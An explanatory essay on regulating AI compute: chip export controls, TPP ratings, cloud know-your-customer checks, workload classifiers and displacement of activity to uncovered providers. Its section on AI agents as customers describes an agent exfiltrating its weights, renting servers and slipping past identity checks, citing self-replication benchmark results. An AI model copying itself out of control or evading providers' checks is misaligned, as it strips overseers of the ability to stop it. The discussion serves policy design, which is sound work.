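# Regulating Cloud Computing, AI Chips and Data Centres: How the Scope of a Rule Changes Behaviour

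## Chips, data centres and cloud services, and where the law attaches to them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two broad ways. Some rules require companies that develop or deploy AI models to do things such as test a model before release or report serious incidents. Other rules apply to compute, the processing capacity used to train and run those models. These rules bind the firms that make AI chips (processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI), house them in data centres, or rent them out as cloud services. Compute rules became a major policy tool in October 2022, when the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and most of the important ones since have also been American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, is responsible for the American rules.

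A chip changes hands several times before anyone trains a model on it, and a government can intervene at each handover. Its choice of handover determines which firms must comply and which can carry on as before, perhaps gaining business from those that must. This section follows the Nvidia H100 through these handovers as an example. The chip was released in 2022, and US rules restrict its sale to China.

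### Design, fabrication and packaging

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100 chip but owns no factory that could make it. The design determines the chip's speed, which largely determines whether exporting it requires a US licence. The design files are also subject to export controls. BIS treats both sending controlled technology abroad and showing it to a foreign person inside the United States as exports.

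Few firms design chips of this class. According to *AI Chip Production*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. These are estimates, because chip companies don't consistently publish unit sales. The documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most figures a 90 per cent interval that spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon.

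Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by other firms), which etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. This is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. TSMC took 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent. Both figures cover all foundry work, including phone chips, so neither shows TSMC's share of AI chips alone.

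An H100 can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. US export law still applies to it through what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. A product made abroad can be subject to US export law if it derives directly from specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that does or that has a "major component" that does. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Each rule adds its own conditions about the type of product and its destination or recipient. A foreign manufacturer may well not know whether all the conditions apply, so BIS publishes a model certificate that a supplier can use to warn the next firm in the supply chain.

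Next, a packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of fast memory and seals them into one component. TSMC also does much of this work, and Counterpoint Research reports that supply of advanced packaging is tight. BIS's rule on chipmaking equipment defines chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging.

### Server assembly

An H100 has to be built into a server before it can be used. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro usually put eight in each server, and newer Nvidia chips go into racks of 72.

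BIS controls computers that contain controlled chips as well as the chips themselves, because otherwise an exporter could avoid the controls by installing the chip in a computer first. When BIS revised its chip rules in October 2023, a company asked it to exempt machines that contain a single controlled chip and aren't meant to evade the law. BIS refused, saying that building in the chip changes the technical character of the whole machine (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The control on computers covers only general-purpose machines, however. BIS said that it does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencers as general-purpose computers, and that it never intended the rules to cover telecommunications equipment.

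### FLOP and TPP

Rules of this kind need a measure of computing power, and two recur in the cases, both based on the FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and AI models perform enormous numbers of them. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as one training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). Its first measure, in 2022, was trillions of "operations" per second, and exporters complained that nobody had defined an operation. The 2023 revision replaced that measure with TPP, which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved (National Law Review, 2026). The rate is doubled because each step contains a multiplication and an addition.

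For the H100 working on 16-bit numbers, the peak is about 989.5 trillion operations a second, with multiplications and additions already counted separately:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

On 8-bit numbers the same chip runs about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives 15,832. The bit-length factor is meant to keep the result from depending on the number format in which the maker advertises the chip.

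Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' ratings. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,700, and a rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips, at 36,000 each, has 2,592,000. TPP does not measure memory, so the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has the same rating of 15,832 although it runs many AI models faster.

Researchers who count chips across the whole industry tend to use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3. The ratios between chips are usually about the same in this unit as in TPP.

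### Moving the chip across a border

The finished server now goes to a buyer, and here the vocabulary of export control matters. The BIS regulations distinguish three movements:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A *re-export* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Malaysian buyer sells the server to the firm across the road, that is a transfer, even though nothing has crossed a border.

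Goods that only pass through a country count as exports to their final destination, so a shipment to China that stops in Singapore is still an export to China.

An export licence is government permission for one of these movements. Applicants for a licence to ship AI chips must state each item's aggregate TPP, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS may judge applications case by case or announce in advance that it will refuse them by default. It also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that let sellers who meet set conditions ship without applying.

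Two lists largely determine who needs a licence. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk, wherever they are. Country Group D:5 lists the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not among them, so the chip rules usually say "Macau or Country Group D:5".

Much also depends on what the seller knew. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as National Law Review points out, so avoiding obvious questions does not protect a seller. BIS can check a buyer before granting a licence and inspect the goods after delivery. But its officers abroad are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and in practice they depend on that country's cooperation.

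### The data centre

Once the buyer installs the server in a data centre, the host country has more power over it than the exporting country does. A data centre needs land, building consent and a large supply of electricity, and a planning authority or grid operator can refuse any of these or attach conditions. Most of these permits exist for reasons unrelated to AI.

Outsiders can also roughly estimate how many chips a building holds from the power it draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 H100s. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

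Ownership at this stage is about as concentrated as chip design. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A hyperscaler is a company that builds data centres on the largest scale. Google alone has roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The data miss some owners, so the five companies' true share may be somewhat lower.

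### Renting the chip out

Many AI developers never buy the chips they use. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for computing capacity, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Epoch AI now keeps separate estimates of who uses compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*), because a list of chip owners doesn't show who uses the chips.

Cloud companies sell at three levels:

- *Infrastructure as a service* (IaaS) is the rental of machines. A customer hires a server with eight H100s by the hour from a provider such as CoreWeave and runs whatever software it likes.
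- *Platform as a service* (PaaS) adds a managed environment for building things. On Amazon's SageMaker, a customer supplies data and code while Amazon sets up and runs the machines.
- *Software as a service* (SaaS) is finished software used over a network. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using AI chips, but has no say in what the chips do beyond the question.

Rules on compute mostly aim at IaaS, because customers can use it to train their own models. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) limit their scope to IaaS and those platform services that leave customers free to decide how to use the hardware, which excludes ready-made models. They also prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud company", since a firm like Meta runs huge data centres mainly for itself and a rule on cloud sales alone would not cover it.

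The rental market is less concentrated than ownership and is becoming less so, while ownership is becoming more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the $167.7 billion spent on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61 per cent, down from the 63 per cent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported for a year earlier. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle at 4 per cent, SpaceX/xAI at 3 and CoreWeave at 2. AI services make up only about a third of this market, so the shares are a loose guide to who rents out AI chips, but they do show that customers have alternatives to the big three.

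### What a provider can check

A sale and a rental give a government very different amounts of control. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, compared them on four points:

| Object of control | Chip after sale | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can block users by location or jurisdiction, if it checks who they are |
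| User | First buyer only | Provider can verify each customer and refuse some |
| Use | None | Provider sees how much compute a customer uses, a clue to the scale of the project |
| Later changes | None | Provider can limit or cut off access at any time |

The column on sold chips slightly understates the law's reach. A change of user or use after delivery is an in-country transfer and may need a licence, and a government can punish violations it discovers. Heim and Egan are describing practical control, and in practice a seller in California cannot see what happens to a server in Johor. They note that mechanisms built into the chips could one day change this.

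The right-hand column depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Banks have long had to verify their clients' identities and watch for signs of fraud, and a KYC rule for compute would require cloud providers to do the same. Heim and Egan's version would apply only above a set amount of compute, so providers wouldn't have to check ordinary customers. Heim and Egan also suggest that providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region.

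Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they bill for usage. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute the training took. They could not confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

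When a company in Shanghai rents access to a server in Malaysia, nothing is shipped, so it is not obvious that an export rule applies. Heim and Egan wrote in December 2023 that the controls then in force did not forbid such rentals. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that supplying chips to a data centre for that purpose has been illegal since 2023.

### Where rules on models begin

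Once the customer starts to train a model, separate laws on models may apply, such as the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, regardless of whose chips the developer used.

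A current example of a rule on infrastructure is the one BIS posted on 16 November 2026, which takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies regardless of what those companies do with the capacity.

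The American threshold is a rate of computation and the European one is a total number of operations, but they can be roughly compared using the H100. The BIS limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. At peak speed, that many chips would take about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, which is common in real training runs, they would take a little over a year.

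## The arguments for and against regulating compute alongside models

The AI Act binds developers regardless of who owns their chips, so anyone who wants to regulate compute as well has to explain what rules on models would miss. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of AI's main ingredients to govern, and that governments can't prevent the worst harms by regulating only the use of finished models. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI at the time, and most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes.

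### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The argument for regulating compute assumes that compute affects what a model can do. As evidence, Sastry and colleagues point to the growth in compute used for notable models, which doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers bought more because performance improved fairly predictably as they added compute, a regularity known as a scaling law. These laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict any particular ability, so the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

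The rest of the case depends on four properties of the hardware. The first is that large amounts of it are hard to hide. A cluster that can train a leading model contains tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts, and its builder needs permits and a grid connection. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also don't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI.

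The owner of a chip can also withhold it by refusing a customer or, as a last resort, unplugging the machine. While one customer uses a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use it. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and a government can't recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

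Compute is also easy to count, because chips have published speeds that a regulator can add up, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, few firms supply compute. Chip design and manufacture are concentrated, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can influence these firms can therefore influence most of the world's supply, at least until competitors appear.

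None of this shows that a government needs to regulate compute, since it could instead restrict harmful uses of AI, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that would be inadequate for the most severe risks. First, running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it, so nobody can find all the copies once the model has leaked or its developer has published it. Second, a model with few users can still cause severe harm. If a model helped one person to design a pathogen, the design could spread without any further use of AI. A company might also cause serious harm with a model that it used only internally.

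These are good reasons for a government to act during training, when the developer still depends on a large, visible data centre. But they don't by themselves show that the government should involve anyone except the developer, whom the AI Act already binds. The argument for involving the data centre's owner is that a regulator otherwise has to rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

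### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines as well as banks, because airlines verify passengers' identities and can deny them boarding. They propose four roles for providers, each filling a gap in regulation aimed at developers.

A provider can be a *securer*. A law on models can require a developer to protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model. But when the developer rents machines, the provider controls the firmware, much of the network and the locks on the building. Any security improvement the provider makes there protects all its customers. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good providers could stop opportunistic attackers if their customers also took precautions, but almost certainly could not stop well-resourced groups working for a state.

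As a *record keeper*, the provider records who used large amounts of compute and when. A regulator that depends on developers' filings may never learn of a developer that files nothing. The provider's records would show that someone had rented a large cluster, and could help investigators trace a system to a company after an incident. This role requires no active inspection, and Heim and colleagues would often let providers keep the records private until a law or warrant required disclosure.

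A *verifier* compares records with claims. If a developer says it used its cluster to train several small models, none large enough to fall under the law, the provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that claim. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, similar to tax audits, for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

The provider can also act as an *enforcer* by stopping a developer's computation directly, or slowing it down during an investigation, while a regulator can fine the developer or order it to stop. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role separate from verification, since the police may have grounds to cut off a customer that the provider's checks have cleared. Sastry and colleagues add that providers shouldn't decide alone who gets access, because they earn money by granting it.

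All four roles work best when the provider and the developer are different companies, but often they aren't. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and the providers that serve OpenAI and Anthropic have had large financial stakes in them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their remedies include whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and licences for providers. For in-house compute, the proposal therefore amounts to government inspection and loses much of the efficiency of using a private intermediary.

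### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The proposal also depends on what a provider knows. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and sorted the available information into layers, which the table summarises.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
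| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | Chip activity, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, model settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Billing records are the most reliable of these. A provider can use them to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and by the time the customer had them. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 7.7 × 10^25 on 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore be sure, without checking anything else, that the customer did not use those chips for a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a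 US executive order that was in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

The provider can't tell from the same records whether the customer crossed the European threshold of 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16-bit work on the cluster would total about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If all of that went into one model, the model exceeds the threshold, but it may fall below if a third or more went into smaller experiments or answering users' questions. To find out, the provider has to distinguish training from *inference*, which means running a finished model.

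Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that numerical precision is unlikely to reliably distinguish training a model from running it (inference). Developers often run finished models on less precise numbers than they used in training, but some also train on low-precision numbers. Energy use is a more promising signal. Inference passes data through the model once, while training adds a second pass to compute how each weight should change. The second pass takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training needs roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text.

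In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used this difference and others to build a classifier. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the customer's code, data or model. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. It does worse when a customer disguises the work, and detected between 43 and 87 per cent of training in the hardest tests.

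Whether 98 per cent is good enough depends on how a regulator uses it. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. At 3 per cent, a provider that ran 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would still flag about 300. That would be tolerable if the provider first excluded every customer too small to matter and then only asked the rest for an explanation, which is close to what Heim and colleagues recommend. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments also used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, while frontier training uses tens of thousands.

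The readings must also be genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant can usually trust them because it controls the machine. A government monitoring a company's own data centre can't, because the company could send it false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to solve this by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The operator can't fake this signal in software. It can disguise the work by changing the computation itself, but in the tests that slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, a serious penalty when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. They tested only one chip, and a real scheme would need access to the building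 and probably permanent monitoring on site.

Even a reliable classifier would show only that a customer was training a model. Rules on models would still have to address the training data and required safety tests.

### AI agents as customers

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers worry that an agent might copy its own weights out of its developer's control and then look for chips to run on, perhaps by renting them. A law on models would then be of limited help, because it binds the developer, and fining the developer doesn't switch off the copy. The company that hosts the copy can switch it off, and Heim and colleagues list a system that spreads like a computer worm as one thing a provider might disable.

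The UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills involved, which include obtaining resources, extracting weights, setting up a copy on new compute and keeping it running. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so a score of 50 per cent could reflect a success rate of only about 7 per cent per attempt, if the attempts are independent. RepliBench also scores each skill separately and does not test whether an agent can complete the whole sequence, where a single failure could end the attempt. On the other hand, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable. The results show that models had many of the necessary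 skills by then, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent could rent a server today and keep it while people were trying to shut it down.

If the risk is real, a know-your-customer check is an obvious obstacle, since an agent has no passport or registered company, but it is not a secure one. Heim and colleagues note that websites already claimed in 2024 to generate convincing photographs of false identity documents. They suggest that providers use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks do, which can include commissioning a report on a customer's ultimate owners.

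The larger difficulty is that most proposals would apply such checks only to customers with enough compute to train a frontier model, to spare everyone else. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so an agent that rented them would fall far below the threshold. The provider would also struggle to recognise the agent, because identifying a particular model currently requires access to the customer's code or data, so somebody else would have to tell the provider which account to close. An agent that broke into other people's machines would not be a customer at all. The argument about agents therefore supports good records and a fast way to cut off an account more than it supports the high compute thresholds that dominate current proposals.

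### Confidentiality

Companies that rent compute don't want their provider, their competitors or a foreign government to learn what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback of regulating compute. Even the amount of compute behind a model can be a trade secret, because rivals can use it to work out what they would have to spend to match the model. Each additional file a government holds also creates another chance of a leak.

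The usual reply is that a regulator needs very little information. Providers could keep usage data to themselves and report only suspected violations, and Rahman and Tajdari stress that their readings contain nothing about the content of the work. This reply is persuasive for billing records and once-a-second readings, but less so for finer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled their sensor ten million times a second, and they cite other researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 samples, so a rule could reasonably require coarser data.

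A more ambitious reply is confidential computing. A sealed area of the chip lets a customer prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a given safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, but nobody had fully validated it for such uses in commercial service.

Neither reply does much to reassure a customer who is worried about the provider's home government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when directed. A German or Indian company might accept oversight by its own regulator but object to oversight by an American one. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer's country is an ally, providers report to that country's authorities, which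 would require an agreement with each ally.

### Compliance costs and the concentration of power

On the cost of regulation, Sastry and colleagues cite critics including Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued for light regulation of technology. He argues that digital businesses grew quickly because they rarely had to ask permission to compute. A threshold that affects three companies today may affect hundreds in a few years, as ordinary firms use more compute.

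Sastry and colleagues answer that rules should exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, and that governments should revisit the thresholds regularly. The customers Heim and colleagues have in mind spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single project, so an identity check would be a trivial expense. This answers the objection about the cost to customers as long as the government keeps the threshold up to date. The cost to providers is harder to dismiss, because a small GPU rental firm with one very large customer might need much the same legal staff and monitoring software as Amazon, with far less revenue to pay for them. Heim and colleagues concede that the rules could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud companies, and they propose free, open-source verification tools. They also warn that rules in one country could drive customers to providers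 elsewhere, which is a large enough objection to need separate treatment.

Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard also object to the power such rules would create, regardless of what the rules cost. Sastry and colleagues take this objection seriously. A state that could decide who may use large amounts of compute would control an increasingly important economic resource, and could use that control to suppress dissent or favour well-connected companies. A mechanism for switching off chips remotely would also attract hackers.

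The cloud companies would gain power as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers and also sell their own AI products, so a law requiring them to monitor customers and sometimes cut them off would make them police their competitors. Heim and colleagues respond that the government should set the criteria, customers should be able to appeal, and competition law might have to loosen the ties between providers and developers. These safeguards are sensible, but a government in a hurry is more likely to omit them than any other part of the scheme. The danger depends heavily on the provider's role, because a duty to shut customers down gives it much more power over them than a duty to keep records, which adds little.

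### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and chips keep getting cheaper for a given speed. A compute threshold that catches every dangerous model this year will therefore miss equally capable ones later. Estimates of the pace are uncertain. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in a little over three years. If it halved every eight months, that would take just over two years.

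Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency also helps the leading developers. The cost of matching last year's best model falls, but as long as more compute still improves performance, the best model at any given time will come from someone with a very large cluster. This answers the objection if the main risks come from abilities that no earlier model had, because a regulator that watches the largest clusters will then be looking in the right place. But if the risk lies in a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a weapon, compute rules only delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap. The delay may still be valuable, since governments and companies can use it to prepare defences.

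Specialised models are a harder case. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The US executive order of 2023 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. Sastry and colleagues admit that if small models of this kind can do great harm, compute rules may miss them or burden a lot of harmless work.

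This objection also conflicts with the one about cost. A government has to raise its threshold as compute use grows to keep ordinary companies out of the rules, but lower it to keep up with gains in efficiency. No single threshold can do both, which is one reason Heim and colleagues would add other indicators, such as the type of training data.

### Running models instead of training them

*Beyond Training* (2026) states the last objection bluntly: "Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training." Developers can now improve a finished model's answers by having it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best, so a model that stayed under a training threshold may perform like one that exceeded it. *Beyond Training* attributes this point to Pistillo and Villalobos, who list extra computation at the time of use as one of four ways around such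 thresholds. It reports an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful as a first filter but aren't enough on their own.

Inference has also long made up much of the work that AI chips do. Sastry and colleagues quote estimates from before ChatGPT that inference used 60 per cent of the energy Google spent on machine learning and made up 90 per cent of machine-learning work at Amazon's cloud division. The figures are old and measure different things, but they show that a rule covering only training would have left out most AI computing even then.

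*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could start to look more alike at the hardware level, which would undermine the classifiers described above. It also finds that nobody has yet produced a full framework for governing inference.

Defenders of compute rules can reply that providers can at least see who has the most capacity for inference, even if they miss small deployments. A government can also avoid having to distinguish training from inference by regulating capacity regardless of its use, as the BIS rule of November 2026 does. Such a rule doesn't become obsolete when developers move their spending from training to inference. The drawback is that it treats a company that serves a harmless shopping assistant the same as one that trains a weapons model if both rent the same number of chips.

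## How a partial rule can move activity to less safe providers

Every compute rule has limits on what it covers, such as the capacity threshold in the BIS rule of November 2026. The rule's effect depends largely on how firms near those limits respond. If they move their work from covered providers to uncovered ones, which this section calls displacement, the rule may reduce risk less than it appears to, or even increase it.

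### Five responses to a compute rule

A customer's most direct response to a partial rule is to switch from a provider the rule covers to one in a country or category it doesn't cover, as Chinese companies did when they rented restricted chips in South-East Asia. Moving is easier for a cloud customer than for a factory, because the customer only has to copy its data and software to other machines.

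A customer can also split its activity so that each piece stays under a threshold. Banks call this "structuring" when someone breaks up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. If providers had to report any customer that used more than 1,000 chips, a company that needed 3,000 could rent 750 from each of four providers, or open four accounts at one provider through shell companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that providers look for a single owner behind several accounts and share information about customers who buy from several of them. It adds that a government could investigate large buyers itself while there are still few of them. Splitting makes a threshold easier to evade for inference than for training. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so spreading them across sites slows the run, whereas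 copies of a finished model can run in different places without exchanging data.

Suppliers can respond by redesigning a product so that it falls outside the rule's definition. Nvidia did this with slower chips for China after the 2022 controls. If a rule covered only rented machines, a cloud company could try something similar by adding a layer of software and selling the same capacity as a managed platform.

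The fourth response is to switch to another supplier's chips, as some Chinese developers have done with Huawei's. These chips may be worse and give the buyer less computing for its money, but the buyer's orders help pay for the supplier's next generation of chips.

Finally, a provider may refuse lawful customers because it fears liability. The rule doesn't require this, and the provider may have no particular suspicion of the customers it turns away. Some of them will then look for a provider the rule doesn't cover, so refusals can displace customers who were willing to comply.

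### A simple model of displacement

Suppose that each unit of activity at a covered provider carries one unit of risk, and that a rule causes *N* units to leave. A share *L* of them reappears at uncovered providers, where each unit carries *r* times as much risk. The total then changes by

*N* × (*L* × *r* − 1)

Risk falls only if *L* × *r* is less than 1, or in other words if *L* is below 1/*r*.

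If 100 units of activity leave the covered providers and 40 reappear at uncovered ones with three times the risk per unit, the covered providers lose 100 units of risk and the uncovered ones gain 120. Total risk rises by 20, even though activity has fallen by 60 per cent. A regulator that looked only at the firms it supervised would record a complete success. When the risk ratio *r* is three, total risk stays the same if a third of the activity reappears, and rises if more does. That threshold is a half when *r* is two and a tenth when *r* is ten. If the uncovered providers are safer, *r* is below one and displacement can't increase total risk.

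The model omits much, including the customers who stay with covered providers. If another 900 units remain there and the rule makes them only 3 per cent safer, risk falls by 27 units, which outweighs the increase of 20.

The simple formula also treats all activity as equally risky, but a rule's effect depends on which customers move as well as how many. A rule that deters a few dangerous customers altogether could be worth having even if many harmless ones moved. But dangerous customers may also be the most determined to carry on. Suppose that 10 of the 100 units carry 90 per cent of the risk, and that only those 10 reappear. *L* is then 10 per cent, and the formula predicts that risk will fall by 70. But those 10 units carried 90 units of risk, which triple to 270, so total risk rises by 170.

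Delay and cost don't appear in the formula either. If a developer has to spend six months finding new chips, that delay may be all that an export control was meant to achieve. The 60 units that stopped in the first example may have included valuable medical research, yet their loss is pure gain under the formula. Loss of oversight is harder to quantify. Once activity has moved to a provider that keeps no records for the regulator, the government can no longer estimate *L* or *r*, and it has nobody to ask if it later needs to trace or stop a particular customer.

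### Carbon leakage

Climate policy has the longest record of measuring displacement. An emissions trading system makes firms hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to produce elsewhere. Economists call the result carbon leakage, and usually express it as the rise in emissions outside the system divided by the fall inside it. Because this ratio is based on emissions rather than output, such as tonnes of steel, it already allows for dirtier factories abroad and so corresponds to *L* × *r*. The policy raises total emissions only if the ratio exceeds 100 per cent, and in the worked example above it was 120 per cent.

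Economists who simulate these policies tend to expect moderate leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies and found an average rate of 27 per cent across 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. Estimated leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10 per cent of global emissions the policy covered. In one simulation, leakage through trade competition fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's efforts.

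Studies of what firms actually did have mostly found less movement. Dechezlepretre, Muûls and Stoerk (2021) examined the emissions by region of 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 covered by the European system. These companies should have found it easiest to move because they already had sites in several places, but the study found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. A later version, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, reports the same result for countries with lax climate policies and for energy-intensive companies. Chen and colleagues pooled the measured effects on trade in goods and on transfers within companies, and neither pooled effect differed significantly from zero.

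Other research on trade does find some leakage. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimate that leakage offset about 13 per cent of the emissions that carbon prices saved in cement and steel. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020, puts the average at 14 per cent and the median at about 3 per cent. The much lower median suggests that leakage is small in most sectors and large in a few. Rates were much higher in basic metals and in small open economies.

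These low averages are only weak evidence that compute rules would drive little activity elsewhere. The European system gave vulnerable industries many of their permits free during most of the years studied, so firms had little reason to leave.

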